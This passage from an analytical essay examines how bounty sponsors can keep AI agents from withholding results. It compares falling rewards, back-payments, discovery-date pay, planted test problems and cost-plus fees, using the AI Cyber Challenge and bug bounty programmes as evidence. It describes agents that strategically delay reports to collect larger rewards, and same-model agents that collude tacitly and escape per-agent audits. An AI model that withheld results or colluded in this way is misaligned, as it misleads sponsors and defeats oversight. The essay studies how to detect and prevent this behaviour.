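A proof that a flaw existed was worth two points at the start and one at the end, while the value of a working repair fell from six points to three. All seven systems submitted each new proof as soon as they had it. Several teams could score for the same flaw, so they did not need to rush to claim it before a rival. Zhang and colleagues attribute the early submissions to the scoring rules, which took away points for delay but didn't treat a correct duplicate as an error.

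Repairs were different, because wrong submissions lowered a team's accuracy and therefore its score for the whole challenge. A team lost 6 percent of its score if half of its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were wrong. Three teams wrote repairs for suspected flaws that their systems had failed to trigger, and all three delayed submitting them. One waited at least 45 minutes, another waited until half the time had passed, and the third submitted 30 minutes before the deadline. Waiting until halfway reduced a repair's value from 6 points to 4.5.

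The teams delayed to avoid penalties for bad work, not to get a larger reward. A sponsor who punishes errors heavily can therefore bring back some of the delay that a falling reward removes. People wrote the submission rules for these systems, so the contest is good evidence of how developers respond to a falling reward but weaker evidence of how an agent would respond by itself.

A falling reward works badly when nobody can solve the problem yet. Suppose the reward starts at $30,000 and falls by $500 a week, and in week 20 a new AI model makes it possible to solve the problem for $25,000. By then the reward is only $20,000, so nobody will use the model to claim it. The sponsor then has to start again with a higher reward. If agents expect that, they may wait for the new offer.

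### Growth slow enough to prevent withholding

A sponsor can let the reward grow, but more slowly than r + λ, which means by no more than $210 a week in the original bounty. This proposal is based on the timing rule, and its main difficulty is that the sponsor doesn't know λ.

The rediscovery studies put λ somewhere between roughly 0.1 and 3 percent a week. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent a week, the most a $10,000 reward can safely grow is therefore between $20 and $310 a week, depending on λ. If the sponsor chooses $210 and λ is really 0.1 percent, a holder plans to wait about 452 weeks.

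Preventing agents from postponing their search requires even slower growth. An agent with costs of $5,000 starts at once only if the reward grows by no more than $105 a week, and for an agent with costs of $9,000 the limit is $21 a week. An agent whose costs exceed the starting reward does not start until 1/k, or 47.6 weeks, after the reward reaches those costs. Slower growth reduces how much the sponsor overpays during those 47.6 weeks, but does not shorten them.

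### Surprise increases with back payments

A sponsor who buys many results can raise the reward without warning and pay the difference to people who reported recently. Dropbox did this in September 2017, when it more than tripled its bounties, offering up to $32,768 for critical flaws, and topped up critical reports from the previous six months. The top-ups for that year's reports came to more than $28,000. When it first introduced cash rewards, Dropbox also paid $10,475 to researchers who had already reported critical flaws without expecting money.

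Making reward increases unpredictable may not be enough to prevent withholding. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a flaw and might triple the reward at any time. A finder with a k of 2.1 percent a week gains by waiting if the chance of an increase is more than about 1 percent a week. If that chance is 2 percent, holding the flaw until the increase is worth about $14,600 on average, compared with $10,000 for reporting it immediately.

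A promise to top up payments for reports from the previous 26 weeks reverses this. Reporting now is then worth about $18,000, because the holder collects $10,000 immediately and has a good chance of receiving the other $20,000 later, which no rival can take away.

For this to work, researchers have to know about the top-ups in advance, while the date of the increase stays secret. Dropbox described its payment as a way to kick-start the new rates and did not promise to repeat it. The payment therefore shows that the method is practical, but not that it changed when people reported. A programme on Bugcrowd instead applied its higher payouts only to flaws submitted after 2 October 2023. Anyone who learned of such a date in advance would have a reason to wait for it.

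Top-ups are easy to administer because the sponsor can calculate them from its own records, but the sponsor has to pay more for results it already has. They also don't suit a bounty for a single solution, since the sponsor has no reason to raise the reward after somebody has claimed it.

### A clock that starts with the report

A payment that grows with time does not reward withholding if the growth starts when the researcher reports. Facebook introduced such a bonus in 2021 to compensate researchers for slow payment. It added 5 percent if payment took 30 to 59 days, 7.5 percent for 60 to 89 days, and 10 percent for 90 days or more, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Announces Time Bonus Payouts For Bug Hunters* (2021).

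If Facebook takes 90 days to pay a $30,000 reward for a flaw, the researcher receives an extra $3,000, but keeping the flaw secret for 90 days before reporting it would earn nothing extra. Reporting early also protects the researcher from rivals during those 90 days.

A reader on Slashdot worried that researchers would write obscure reports to slow the process down. Another replied that the clock started only once Facebook had enough information to reproduce the flaw. That rule prevents researchers from gaining time this way but gives the company some control over when the clock starts. The second reader expected Facebook to abuse that control. A sponsor could reduce this problem by letting a third party decide when a report is complete.

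Meta's time bonus is too small to attract much new work, and it doesn't help the sponsor find the right price. It mainly removes a reason to take a result elsewhere. The company may have dropped it, since its *Payout guidelines*, which now cover Facebook, mention bonuses for loyal researchers but no time bonus. Paying promptly is simpler. GitLab's *We are increasing bounties in our bug bounty program* (2019) describes paying part of the bounty as soon as staff have assessed a report.

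### Paying by the date of discovery

A sponsor could let the reward rise but pay the amount that applied when the agent found the solution, using the agent's logs to establish the date. In the weekly bounty, an agent that finished in week 1 would receive $11,000 whether it reported then or in week 37. It would gain nothing by waiting and might lose the reward to a rival. This is still a proposal, although the US Securities and Exchange Commission does something related when it reduces awards to whistleblowers who delay reporting.

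An agent can defeat the scheme by postponing its search. The agent that can solve the problem for $5,000 waits until week 42.6 to start, and its log accurately records that it found the solution that week. It collects $52,600 without withholding anything. Discovery dates are therefore more useful for results that an agent finds by accident while working on something else.

The sponsor also needs complete logs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams chose which records to send to the organisers. Zhang and colleagues had access to the competition's database and spoke to every team, but could offer only likely explanations for why two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through. A firm that keeps control of its agent can also repeat an old discovery as if it were new, so the sponsor would probably have to run the agent on its own computers, though a firm may not want to hand over its best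 model.

### Rivals that are really independent

More competition raises λ only if the rivals decide independently. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers bidding agents that belong to different firms but use the same underlying model. These agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, even when each agent's bids look competitive on their own, so an auditor who examines one agent at a time misses the coordination. The paper instead estimates how many independent decision-makers a market contains, which a bounty sponsor also needs to know.

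Using different models as rivals may help prevent collusion, but a difference in size is not enough. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened this effect, but when the models differed only in size, the larger one could set a high price and the smaller one followed. A sponsor should therefore look for rivals with different levels of patience and different owners.

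These agents set prices repeatedly, while a bounty for one solution ends with the first claim. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) also warns that high prices do not prove that agents are enforcing an agreement. The test is whether they would punish a member that undercut the others. Similarly, two agents that claim late may each be following the timing rule without any agreement.

Rivals also must cover their costs, which limits how many will compete for one reward. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) finds that giving everything to the winner and dividing the reward equally are both inefficient. The best contract in its model guarantees the losers something but pays the winner more. The sponsor only has to know who made the breakthrough, not how hard anyone worked. But in an open bounty, paying losers would attract entrants who do no work, so the sponsor would have to limit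 who can enter.

The sponsor can also search for the solution itself. Its own team has no reason to wait for a higher reward, and other agents cannot easily draw it into an agreement to wait. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) describes a mild version for Firefox. If the company's own staff find a flaw within four days of the code change that exposed it, nobody earns a bounty for it. Mozilla introduced the rule to avoid paying for obvious, short-lived errors, but someone holding a finished result has a reason not to delay if they know the sponsor is searching too. However, the sponsor has to pay for its own search as well as the bounties it still awards.

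### Paying for steps

Paying for partial progress reduces the temptation to keep one result secret as a head start on the next. Banerjee and colleagues recommend dividing a large project into many small tasks and paying for each in proportion to its difficulty. When some agents are better than others by the same proportion at every task, immediate sharing also minimizes the expected completion time.

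The sponsor has to know the steps and their difficulty in advance. When a project's tasks follow a fixed order and the best agent has 95 percent of the ability in the field, the sponsor must pay at least $9,500 for a step that should earn $10,000, or prompt sharing is no longer guaranteed. Few sponsors could estimate difficulty that accurately for an unsolved problem. A sponsor who pays for each step of a proof also pays for steps that may lead nowhere.

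Steps are easier to define in software security. Google let researchers report a flaw in its Chrome browser first and send a working attack later, according to 9to5Google. This reduced the risk that somebody else would report the flaw first, and it let Google repair the flaw earlier. The AI Cyber Challenge likewise gave separate points for proving a flaw and for repairing it.

But early, incomplete reports take time to check, and AI tools have added to that work. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now requires researchers to supply a simple, reproducible test case to earn a bounty, partly to reduce time spent on theoretical concerns. GitHub (2026), which also faces a growing queue, is giving researchers with a good record higher payouts and faster responses. Both policies make sense, but they give a newcomer with a promising partial result less reason to report it early.

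### Planted problems

A sponsor can mix real problems with planted ones whose answers it already knows. Suppose it posts ten planted problems that its own copy of a public AI model can solve within a day. They carry the same rising reward as the real problems. If a firm that rents the same model solves all ten but reports each around week 40, bad luck is unlikely to explain the delay.

Planted problems do not remove the gain from waiting, but they make repeated delay easier to detect. They work only if the agent cannot tell which problems are planted. The sponsor also risks paying about $50,000 each for answers it already has, unless the rules let it close a planted bounty early. Ozment considers it cheating the testers if a company secretly reports its own planted flaws, so the sponsor should at least announce that some problems are planted and may close without a winner.

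DARPA used planted problems on a large scale to measure what AI systems could do, not to catch them withholding results. Most of the 63 flaws in the final were handmade, which reduced the chance that they had appeared in the models' training data. The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, so such a test can produce useful results.

The contest also shows how hard it is to know what an agent should have been able to solve. Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard automatic search method under laboratory conditions, and it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competing systems sometimes missed flaws that this basic method could find. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. A sponsor who saw only that reports were missing might have suspected withholding instead.

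Checking the answers can be expensive too. When Zhang and colleagues asked two AI tools to repair the flaws, between 38 and 46 percent of the repairs that passed every automatic test were still wrong. Experts needed a week for each tool to find the errors, although the AI itself cost less than $350 in total. For mathematics, a computer-checked proof would avoid much of this work. But nobody can plant an unsolved theorem, so the sponsor would need a supply of new results it had kept unpublished.

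### Paying for computing plus a fixed fee

The sponsor of an AI agent may be able to measure the cost of the work directly, which is much harder with human researchers. The sponsor could then pay for the agent's computing and add a fixed fee for a successful result. With a fee of $5,000, the agent that needs $5,000 of computing would receive $10,000, and the one that needs $25,000 would receive $30,000. Neither agent would gain by waiting, and the sponsor would pay close to the true cost, as a rising reward is meant to ensure.

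This proposal also removes a reason for rising bonuses in research contracts. If the sponsor pays for each attempt, the firm running the agent does not need a larger bonus after a failure.

In return, the sponsor pays for failed searches. If each search costs $5,000 in computing and one in four succeeds, the sponsor spends an average of $20,000 on computing and $5,000 on the fee for each result. The sponsor therefore needs a spending limit and some evidence that the agent worked on the right problem.

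The price of computing matters even more. If the firm owns its computers and charges $2 for every $1 of cost, it earns more from a longer search and may have an agent continue after finding the answer. The sponsor can avoid this by supplying the computers itself or paying only the measured cost. The fee also has to be larger for harder problems, or firms will use their best agents on easy ones that earn the same fee sooner.

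DARPA came close to this arrangement by giving every finalist $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, while awarding points separately. Zhang and colleagues report that no team used up either budget. But the teams were competing for a high score, so they had little reason to waste computing, and the result doesn't show how a firm would behave if it made a profit on every hour.

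### The schemes compared

Several of these schemes work better together. For example, a sponsor could pay for computing and let the fee fall over time.

| Scheme | Is there still a gain from waiting? | Does it attract hard work? | Main cost | What the sponsor must observe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | No | Yes, if high enough | Overpaying for easy problems | The result | Used |
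| Falling reward | No, delay costs money | Less and less over time | Starting again if nobody succeeds | The report date | Used |
| Growth below r + λ | Only for postponed search | Slowly | A long wait for the right price | Patience and competition | Proposal |
| Surprise increase with top-ups | Little, if promised in advance | Yes | Paying more for old results | Past reports | Used, without a promise |
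| Clock that starts with the report | No | Hardly | A small bonus | When the report was complete | Used |
| Pay by discovery date | Only for postponed search | Yes, but late | Audits | Complete logs | Proposal |
| Independent rivals | Less | Only if rivals can cover their costs | Duplicate searches | Who controls each agent | Used |
| Payment for steps | Little, if priced well | Yes | Steps that lead nowhere | The difficulty of each step | Used in part |
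| Planted problems | Yes, but easier to detect | No direct effect | Paying for known answers | True difficulty | Used to test ability |
| Computing cost plus a fixed fee | No, if computing earns no profit | Yes, if the fee reflects difficulty | Failed searches | Computing used | Proposal, partly tried |
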